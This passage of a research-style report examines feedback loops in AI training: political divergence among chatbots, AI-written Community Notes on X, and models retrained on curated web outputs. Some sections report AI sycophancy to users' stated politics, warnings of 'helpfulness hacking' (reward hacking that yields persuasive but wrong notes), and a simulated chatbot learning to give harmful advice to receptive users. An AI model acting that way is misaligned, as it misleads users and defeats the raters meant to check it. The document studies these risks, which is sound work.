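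The last row of the table is also a check on the earlier results. With full pooling, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% difference was presumably noise. The copies given lighter training on opposite audiences had differed by about the same amount. Their political gap was also similar, at about 0.011 to 0.012 (implied by the values used to calibrate the simulation), compared with 0.009 under full pooling. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differed, but it suggests that light training on even a 90/10 audience may have little political effect.

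Both experiments trained each copy once. They show the effect of more people giving the same kind of feedback, but not what happens when a changed model attracts a different audience.

### A simulated market with four models

To study repeated rounds, Törnberg and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals each follow simple rules. It has 5,000 users and four AI models, each with a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4. The AI models start close to zero, with small random differences. Each AI model is just a number that changes from round to round, and no language model runs in the simulation.

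In each round, a user at position x gives an AI model at position z this score:

score = −α × |x − z| + ρ (only if the user chose this model last time)

The probability that a user chooses a model is proportional to exp(score). The sensitivity α determines how much users care about political fit, and if α is zero, they ignore politics. The bonus ρ represents habit, and the main simulations use ρ = 0.

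Each user then gives feedback equal to their own position plus some random noise. If f is the average feedback from a model's audience, the model moves as follows:

new position = z + η × (f − z) − λ × z

Here η is how strongly the model responds to its audience, and λ is the strength of the pull towards a neutral baseline, which works much like the KL penalty with a fixed reference. In the main simulations, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. A model at 0.10 whose audience averages 0.20 would move up by 0.005 because of the feedback and down by 0.001 because of the baseline, ending at 0.104. It would then be slightly more attractive to users on the right, whose feedback would move it further right.

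With α at 4, small initial differences between the models grew over 100 rounds, and their audiences separated too. A model that began slightly to the left of its rivals usually stayed to their left, and the correlation between initial and final positions was 0.974. The simulated companies had no political aim. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models before each update, the growth largely disappeared, although users still chose on political grounds. Giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect.

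### When small differences grow

The rules lead to an approximate threshold. For small differences, moving an AI model slightly away from the others shifts its audience's average by about 0.41 × α times as much, where 0.41 is the users' average distance from the centre. Feedback from this audience pushes the model outwards, while its own updating and the baseline pull it back. The push is stronger if:

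α > (1 + λ/η) / 0.41

With the main settings, the threshold is 1.2 / 0.41, or about 2.9. Below that value, the differences shrink.

Törnberg and colleagues used the choice experiment to estimate realistic values of α. They imagined a user choosing between two models, one of which is closer to the user's politics by 2d on the scale from −1 to 1. The gap in choices between the two parties is then g = tanh(α × d), so:

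α = atanh(g) / d

For the first task, g was 0.103. If d was 0.10, then α = 0.1034 / 0.10, or about 1.03. At this sensitivity, a user picks the closer model about 55% of the time and the other about 45%, which gives the observed gap of 10 points. Nobody measured d, so the same gap could come from users who care a lot about a small difference or a little about a large one.

| Gap in choices | Assumed d | Sensitivity α | Above the threshold of 2.9? |
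|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | No |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | No |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | No |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | Yes |

The main simulations therefore use a value from the upper end of the range, the only one of the four at which differences grow without habit. Habit makes growth easier because it lets a slight preference build up over several choices. If users return to their previous model as often as they did in the experiment, the same approximation gives a threshold of about 1.8. The two middle rows are just above this threshold, and the first is still below it. A stronger pull to the baseline makes growth harder. Without habit, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 lifts the threshold to about 4.9, higher than all four values.

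The estimates of α also depend on the assumption that the gap reflects politics alone, though part of it may come from reputation. The four simulated models are equally good and cost the same, whereas a real company with a much better product would attract users from both parties and receive mixed feedback. The simulated users' views are fixed, so the simulation cannot show whether the spiral would become stronger or weaker if chatbots changed people's opinions.

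### The link that nobody has tested

No direct evidence supports the third condition. The choice experiment used existing commercial models, and the copies trained on opposite audiences had no users. Nobody has shown that people would notice the differences between such copies, or choose between them on that basis. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a blinded experiment in which people choose between the two copies. It would be fairly inexpensive, since the models already exist.

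Deployed models already differ politically, but this does not mean that feedback caused the difference. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a test by the research group Convovo. Convovo let OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 search the web and asked each model three times whom to vote for in each of 479 US races. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races. Its choices therefore depended heavily on the set-up, possibly including the pages it found. The test used the companies' developer interfaces, and the ordinary chat apps refused the same question.

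Some differences are deliberate. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes openly political chatbots on conservative social media sites and reports that, of the mainstream chatbots tested, only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. A company can give its model a political slant through instructions or selected training data, without learning from its users. Such differences could still start a spiral, because a small initial gap was enough to start one in the simulation. To detect a spiral, researchers would need to track both successive versions of a model and the politics of the people whose feedback trained them. Companies do not disclose enough about their use of feedback for outsiders to do this.

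### Who sets the common target

Pooling worked well in both the training experiment and the simulation, but a real company can only pool the feedback it has. If 70% of its users are Democrats and 30% are Republicans, the pooled feedback will lean Democratic. The company could give each Republican's reaction 2.3 times as much weight, but it would first have to know or infer its users' politics, which many people would consider intrusive.

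Balancing across companies is even harder. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, which would not require companies to exchange their users' conversations. They doubt that companies would keep this up voluntarily, because each has reasons to protect its data and cater to its existing customers. A single company could still test each update by training versions of it on data from several mixes of users and checking how much their political answers differ.

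Someone must also decide what the models should converge on. Averaging the whole population's preferences favours the majority. In the training method described above, an option that 40% of people prefer would lose most comparisons with its rival, and repeated training could make it rare in the answers that everyone receives. Törnberg and colleagues argue that these choices need public participation and oversight, and should not depend on who sends the most feedback. The Manhattan Institute proposes that models stick to accurate facts and stay neutral on lawful differences in values. Another option is to reward answers that people on both sides approve of, as the social network X does with its Community Notes.

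Andrew Hall, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, says that a choice of models with different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also asks whether it is good for people to have an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) mathematically analyses services that retrain on their current users while the users move towards whichever service works better for them. Outcomes are stable only when each group of users ends up with a single service, and the services then make fewer errors for their users than one shared service that retrains in the same way. This clearly benefits tasks like speech recognition, where a service can specialise in an accent. The benefit is less clear for political information,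 because feedback may measure whether users like an answer rather than whether it is true.

### Different answers from one model

A company could also keep both audiences by giving them different answers. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on balanced feedback in which each example identified the user as a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral gave the two groups different answers on about 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen did so on 3% to 4%. In the earlier experiment with separate audiences, Qwen had changed the most and Mistral the least. Some models may adapt to individual users while others shift as a whole, but the researchers ran the test only once for each model.

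Commercial models already adapt in this way when people state their politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models survey questions with and without a short introduction from the user. Without one, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

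The models may have moved less to the left because they had less room to move that way. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, and they picked the one favoured by Democrats 75% of the time. A standard test of political bias may therefore partly measure what a model assumes about the tester. Other studies also found that models adapt to political identity. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a stated ideology changed answers more than any other personal characteristic in every model tested. Agência FAPESP reports on a Brazilian study in which all 21 models adjusted their answers to the user's political side.

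Most people do not tell a chatbot their politics, but one with memory may infer them from past conversations. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the US midterm elections. Each user asked the same questions from their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not shown which answers had used memory, then rated the answers' political slant from −3 to 3.

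With memory on, answers showed a very small shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both times with memory on. One of those answers went to a Democratic user in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. It scored −3, the strongest possible slant towards the Democrats, while an answer to the same person with memory off scored 0. These preliminary results suggest that tailoring is much weaker in ordinary use than in tests where the user announces a party. The tasks also differed, since Törnberg and Schimmel asked for opinions and the Princeton team asked mostly for information.

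None of these studies shows that user feedback caused the tailoring. A model can adapt to a user's politics simply by continuing a conversation in the same spirit. But feedback could strengthen the tailoring, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned which users would reward harmful advice.

Tailoring would weaken one cause of the spiral, since people would have less reason to switch to a product closer to their politics. It would also be harder to detect than a difference between two rival chatbots, because anyone testing from a new account would miss it.

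The harm to users may depend on what they already believe. In a formal model of political advice, Egorov and Sonin (*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, 2026) find that slant matters most when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs conflict, and less when they agree. A voter who likes a policy and is already convinced that it works would lose little from hearing so again. A voter who likes the policy but doubts it works has more to gain from honest advice, and more to lose if the chatbot responds only to the preference.

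## AI-written Community Notes on X

Volunteers on X write short Community Notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, whereas most of the user signals described so far record whether one person liked something. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

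Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, though only people can rate them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's own Community Notes team, report that the daily number of notes reaching helpful status grew by 86% over the following year. The team also trains a note-writing model on what raters found helpful.

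### How the score works

X, then called Twitter, began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early rule recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were favourable, which a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which uses a method called matrix factorisation. The ratings form a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and most cells are empty. The algorithm looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that together reproduce the existing ratings as closely as possible:

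predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all raters to approve of notes, and leniency is how generous one rater is compared with the rest. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from past ratings, without data on raters' politics, but in practice they correspond closely to left and right. Only the note's own helpfulness counts towards publication.

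Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Eight people on the left and two on the right rate two notes. Everyone on the left rates note A "helpful" and nobody on the right does. Half of each group rates note B "helpful" and the other half rates it "somewhat helpful".

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the left | 1.0 | 0.75 |
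| Average rating on the right | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Note A has the higher average, but the formula attributes most of its success to its viewpoint, so note B scores much higher. The real system also effectively requires about ten ratings for a note to reach helpful status and five to reach unhelpful status, and most notes never reach either.

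### A reward for agreement

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a team that included X staff, proposed training AI note writers through "reinforcement learning from community feedback". The method differs from standard reinforcement learning only in its reward. A reward model trained on past ratings predicts how different types of rater would judge a new note, and the scoring formula converts those predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which serves as the reward.

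This would favour notes like B. Enthusiasm from only one side would count for little, unlike in training for engagement, and the larger side would have less of an advantage than when a company pools feedback across parties.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could become very good at writing persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking", a form of reward hacking. More capable models could make it harder to spot, because they can assemble seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim. One proposed remedy is to have one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can judge the dispute without researching everything themselves.

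They also expect pressure towards bland notes, which comes from the formula. A rating cannot exceed 1, so in the example above, a note's helpfulness and the size of its viewpoint can add up to at most 0.6. Any lean towards one side therefore lowers the highest score the note can reach, even when the facts justify the lean. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding new styles and approaches as well as high scores.

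The system's other weakness is its reliance on volunteers. AI models can write far more notes than people have time to rate, and people may stop writing notes if AI produces most of them. The reward model would then have fewer ratings and fewer human-written notes to learn from.

### What X has trained

X has trained a model on community feedback, but it has not published enough to show whether it used the proposed method. Its own AI system, the Community Writer, uses Grok 4.20, which follows detailed instructions, and CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues write that this training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they do not name the algorithm or the reward. CN Grok may have learned through RL, by imitating successful notes, or in some other way. They also do not report repeated rounds of training on reactions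 to CN Grok's own notes, so there is no evidence yet of a compounding loop.

Ratings also influence the Community Writer without changing the weights of the models that write:

- Each model writes up to three drafts, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks the best.
- Another version of Grok, trained to predict whether a note will reach helpful status, rejects weak drafts.
- A further filter compares each draft with the system's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures.
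- After submission, software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that will probably fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

X applies a similar pressure to outside developers. It sets each AI writer's daily note limit by its hit rate (helpful notes minus unhelpful notes, divided by total notes). A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and a 20% hit rate allows 500. Developers therefore have a strong reason to produce notes that raters will approve, even if they never train a model. X's rules forbid them to train foundation or frontier models on its content.

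In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. These figures cover the whole system, including its choice of posts and its deletions, so they do not show how much CN Grok's training contributed.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) independently tested an AI note writer that they had not trained on ratings. Grok 4 Fast searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. From November 2025 to January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on some of the same posts. Li and Bakker compared the AI and human notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, whom they grouped by the viewpoint X's algorithm had inferred. The percentages in the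 table are averages across notes.

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes: "helpful" | Human notes: "helpful" | AI notes: "not helpful" | Human notes: "not helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

AI notes got better ratings than human notes in every group, though their lead was smallest among raters on the right. The lead was also smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of these comparisons, both notes got the same rating, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest. Differences in who rated which notes may therefore explain part of the gap in the table.

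Better ratings did not lead to more published notes. The full sample had these outcomes:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Reached unhelpful status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Median time to helpful status | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

Li and Bakker attribute the lower publication rate to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, most strongly when ratings are few. For example, if that pull had the weight of five ratings, a note that would otherwise score 0.35 would score about 0.18 with five ratings and 0.32 with 50.

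Two further comparisons support this explanation. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached helpful status. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes did, after a median of 4.6 and 5.6 hours respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the second comparison included only 190 AI notes. The timing problem has since eased for X's own system. In June 2026, the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else proposed a note.

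R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 24 active AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026 and gives a more favourable picture. It found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. However, people can write notes on any post, including posts that few others see, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker's comparison of AI and human notes on the same posts is therefore the better guide to the quality of the notes.

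Raters who at least partly approved of a note were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58% versus 51%). Raters with criticisms were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15% versus 22%), but more likely to call them unnecessary (37% versus 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). The AI's advantage was therefore mainly in tone and sourcing, which a writer can improve without making a note more accurate.

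### Revising a draft and retraining a model

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. An experienced contributor requests a note, the AI model Grok drafts it, and others rate it and suggest changes. The system then assesses whether a new version would be a meaningful improvement. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, described the feature as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback".

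Revising a note does not in itself change Grok's weights. If contributors object to an unreliable source, the system can replace it in that note, but Grok may cite the same source under another post. Retraining Grok on the objection could change its notes on every subject. X could use contributors' suggestions for both revision and retraining, but the published evidence concerns revision.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note, 16% asked for more context, and 5% objected to the use of AI. The system adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of editorial corrections, but only 1% of value judgements and 4% of objections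 to AI.

The final version of a note scored significantly higher on average than the first, although individual revisions often lowered the score. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion. Helpfulness scores rose by about 0.085 more when the adopted suggestions included a challenge to a claim. Suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating histories were associated with smaller gains. Criticism of sources, which the system adopted most readily, had no clear effect.

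De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful. That is plausible, but the system replaces badly rated drafts more readily than well-rated ones. Some of those drafts will have scored badly by chance, so their replacements would tend to score higher even without a real improvement. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second, so the raters also changed. A fairer test would compare these revisions with ones that Grok made without seeing any suggestions.

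Few collaborative notes reach the public. Only 1.8% achieved helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number it would need. Li and colleagues had warned of this shortage of raters. Collaborative notes do extend coverage, however, since nobody had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of the posts.

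### Whether agreement tracks truth

Rewarding agreement makes notes more accurate only if accurate notes are more likely to win agreement. Suppose each side approves 80% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones. Each side is then 2.7 times as likely to approve an accurate note as an inaccurate one. If the two sides make their mistakes independently, both are 7.1 times as likely to approve an accurate note (64% versus 9%). But if both sides believe the same misleading source, the second approval adds no information and the ratio falls to 2.7. Training for agreement could favour notes that rely on such sources.

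The evidence on published notes is encouraging. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another in which fact-checkers agreed with notes far more often than they disagreed. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey experiment, notes selected by the algorithm made people less likely to agree with misleading claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines 19,042 posts users had asked Grok to check. X showed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Grok can be wrong, but over a third of the notes on posts it judged accurate dealt with context or minor details without disputing the main claim.

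In the same figures, 93% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate had no visible note, which is the system's main weakness. Notes on divisive subjects have particular difficulty getting published. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never gained enough agreement to be published. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study of 13 countries that found too little moderation of polarising posts around elections. In the formula, an accurate correction that one side resents resembles note A.

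Raters also seem to prefer easy rebuttals. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that when a claim was harder to check, raters complained slightly more often that the note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect. Organised voting can also interfere with ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against it. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals, though the timing does not prove that this one caused the change.

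A model trained on past verdicts could reproduce these gaps. The Community Writer already uses a separate model to predict which posts will get a helpful note, and it skips many of the others. On the largest feed of candidate posts, the system covers 55.8% of posts with successful human notes, down from 73.4% without this filter. The filter saves volunteers' time, and people can still write notes on the posts it skips. But those posts probably include many where an accurate correction would divide raters.

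Most evidence on accuracy comes from human-written notes, so it cannot show whether CN Grok's notes are equally accurate. Meta's model of heart reactions predicted users' reactions well until the company trained a chatbot on it. Fact-checkers could test for a similar problem by comparing CN Grok's notes with Grok 4.20's without knowing which model wrote which. X already has suitable notes, because the Community Writer can submit notes from both models on a random 10% of posts.

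## Models retrained on the outputs that people choose to share

Users can also shape later models without rating anything. Someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a butterfly may get four versions and post the best one online. A company that later scrapes the web for training data will find the posted picture but not the three rejects, so its next model learns from that person's taste. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of JourneyDB, a dataset of pictures from Midjourney's chat server that includes only those users chose to see in higher resolution.

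The same thing happens when someone asks a chatbot for three drafts and publishes one. Opting out of training does not prevent this, because the opt-out covers only the chat, not the published text. Any company can collect that text, including rivals of the company whose model wrote it. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reports that early GPT and Llama models trained partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reports on newer models mostly omit their data sources.

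### How much of the web AI writes

Three groups have estimated this by running detection software on pages from Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled almost half a million English pages for Pew Research Center. The marketing firm Graphite checked 55,400 English articles and listicles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

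| Estimate | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 (mainly AI-written) | 49.9% |

The lower figures include pages from before ChatGPT existed. The estimate of over a third is uncertain because Pew Research Center found a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and these are not a random sample.

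The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others, so language is not the reason. One likely cause is that only Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors. In simplified form:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

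If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 75% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, the true share of AI text is (20 − 2) / (75 − 2), or about 25%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate from pages collected before 2022 and the miss rate from labelled examples. They give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger, because their corrected figures for 2019, when AI can have written hardly any pages, range from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on how well connected the sites are.

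The growth figures also differ. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near half since early 2025. In the same period, Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the previous two years. A steady flow of new AI articles would keep raising that share but would not explain the faster rise. Pages that are not articles may be responsible.

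AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses. It appears on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6% in the most connected. A company that favours well-connected sites when gathering training data would collect less of it. None of these estimates separates text that someone chose from several drafts from text that nobody read before publishing it, and only the first kind reflects a user's preference.

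### The effect of repeated selection

Ferbach and colleagues study a loop in which the model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the chance of picking it is proportional to exp(r(x)), which can be called its value. The update is:

new probability of x = old probability of x × H(x)

H(x) = average of [K × value of x / (value of x + total value of the K − 1 rivals)]

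H(x) is an output's share of the picks divided by its share of everything the model produced. For example, a type of picture might make up 10% of outputs and be preferred to any other type 60% of the time. When people choose between two pictures, a picture of this type is paired with one of another type in 90% of cases and is picked in 60% of those. In the other 10%, both pictures are of this type and each is picked half the time. Its overall chance of being picked is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 59%, so H is 2 × 0.59 = 1.18, and the type's share rises to 11.8%. The share rises to 12.9% with four pictures to choose from, and approaches 14.3% as the number of pictures grows.

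In that last case, the odds of the favoured type rise by a factor of 1.5 in every round, so it grows from 10% to 86% in ten rounds, as flattery did in the earlier example. This is the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when each new model becomes the next reference, even though nobody has built a reward model or set out to train on preferences.

### Why the proof works

The proof rests on a simple property of averages. If two pictures have values of 1.5 and 1, choosing at random gives an average value of 1.25. People choose the better one 60% of the time, which gives 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3. The average after selection is always higher unless all the candidates are equally good. Ferbach and colleagues show that each round raises the average value by at least:

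((K − 1) / K) × variance of the values / highest possible value

The average cannot rise above the highest possible value, so the gains must eventually shrink to zero. Since the gains depend on the variance, it must shrink to zero too. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward.

Some variety survives. If people like forests and beaches equally and everything else less, both remain in their original ratio. Selection cannot create anything new, so the first model must already produce some of the best-liked outputs for later models to favor them.

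The theorem assumes that people's preferences never change and that each model learns the distribution of the picks perfectly. Real models learn imperfectly from limited data, so Ferbach and colleagues also tested a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, an image classifier selected 2,500 of them in place of people, and the generator retrained on those.

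When the classifier favoured images that looked like planes, planes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. In another run, it favoured the images it could classify most confidently. The classes' shares of the output gradually became more unequal, although the reward did not refer to any particular class. People who pick the clearest picture could likewise make some subjects rarer without meaning to.

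### Mixing in original data

The takeover stops if every training set also contains a fixed share of original data. In the example with many candidates, suppose that half of each training set is original data, in which the favoured type makes up 10%. The first round of selection raises its share among the picks to 14.3%, so its share of the whole training set is:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 14.3% = 12.1%

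The next rounds give 13.6% and 14.5%. After ten rounds, the share is 16.2%, and it settles at 16.3%. At that point, selection adds exactly as much as the original data takes away. The final share depends heavily on the amount of original data:

| Original data in each training set | Final share of the favoured type |
|---|---|
| 76% | 12% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% |
| None | 100% |

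The first row matches Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the web in August 2026, if every page with AI text counts as a selected output. On these assumptions, training on today's web would change a model's preferences only slightly. If the AI share kept growing, the effect would grow faster than the share.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average value stays above its starting level when original data is mixed in. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the original data, but only if original data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of each training set. With four candidates, that is more than 75%, so this proof does not cover the half-and-half example. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove that with very many candidates, any fixed share of original data is enough for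 the process to settle, as long as that data includes some of the best-liked outputs. For a small number of candidates, their proof also requires a share above (K − 1)/K, and what happens below that level remains an open question.

Their results are only proofs, but an image generator trained by Ferbach and colleagues behaved as the theory predicts. When two thirds of each training set were original photographs, the ten image classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

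### How model collapse differs

Model collapse is the decay that occurs when each model trains on the unselected output of the one before, and it does not depend on anyone's preferences. If 1% of a model's pictures show a rare bird and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none shows the bird. In that case, neither the next model nor its successors learn to draw it. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer things. Over many generations, rare content disappears and errors build up.

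Selection makes well-liked content more common, including rare content that model collapse would remove. It would narrow a model's output even if the data were unlimited and no content could be lost by chance.

Vu and colleagues describe three ways of updating a model. If developers replace all their data with the latest model's output, quality declines with each generation. If they add the new output to their existing data, the error stays within a limit, which is about 1.64 times (π²/6) the first model's error according to one line of research. Developers can also draw a fixed-size sample from the old and new data combined. Vu and colleagues consider this the most realistic method, because published records for several model families show developers reusing old data. In their own mathematical model, which covers only simple linear models, the error settles under fairly mild conditions if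 every training set includes some original data.

The current view is therefore that collapse is a danger for developers who discard their original data, which few would do. Researchers are still studying how much original data developers need. An earlier proof of stability covered training sets with up to one third AI output. Ferbach and colleagues extended it to any proportion, provided the model can match the original data closely enough.

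Keeping old data slows selection but does not stop it, so it is a weaker defence against selection than against collapse. Suppose each round adds a batch of selected outputs, the same size as the original dataset, to everything collected before. In the running example, the favoured type reaches about 21% after ten rounds and is still growing, because original data is by then only one eleventh of the total. To hold the favoured type at 16%, the developer would have to keep original data at half of every training set, by finding more of it or giving the old data more weight.

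### Models that train on each other's outputs

Vu and colleagues tested how models change when they train on each other's outputs as well as their own, without any selection by users. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on some of the same text from books. For 15 generations, half of each copy's training data came from the latest outputs of both copies.

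Each copy learned from the other. The science model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's error on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Their errors in their own subjects barely changed, but when all the training data came from the models, the mathematics model's error on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

The copies also became more alike. The similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the copies did not exchange outputs, similarity fell slightly, to 0.70. Similar results with two other small models suggest that the pattern is not specific to one model, but the researchers could not afford to train large models from scratch.

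Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, added selection and found that more of it can make a model worse at satisfying its own users. They trained two image generators on CIFAR-10 and used a formula to select images by colour, with the first generator's imagined users preferring warm colours and the second's preferring cool ones. The researchers then raised the share of selected images in the first generator's training data from 50% to 60%.

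This helped when at most 30% of the first generator's AI-made training images came from the other generator. With a larger share, the extra selected images lowered its score for warm colours, because too many came from the other generator, which was moving towards cool ones. A company that trains on popular images from the web could have the same problem if the people who made them popular have different tastes from its customers.

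Zhang and colleagues also prove that two such models settle into a stable state if both keep enough original data. They then tested two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on the kind of text the other worked with. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the other's kind of text. A company that tests a model only on its main task could therefore miss changes caused by other models' data.

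### Users with different tastes

Ferbach and colleagues assume everybody has the same taste. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average value still rises when tastes vary, but they treat the variation as random noise added separately to each candidate. Real tastes are more consistent, since a person who dislikes cats will probably dislike all the cat pictures.

That consistency can preserve variety. Suppose there are only two types of picture, and half the users favour each type by 1.5 to 1. If people choose from many candidates, a type that starts at 10% of the pictures grows slowly until both types reach 50%, even without any original data. But if fewer than 40% of users favoured a type, it would still die out.

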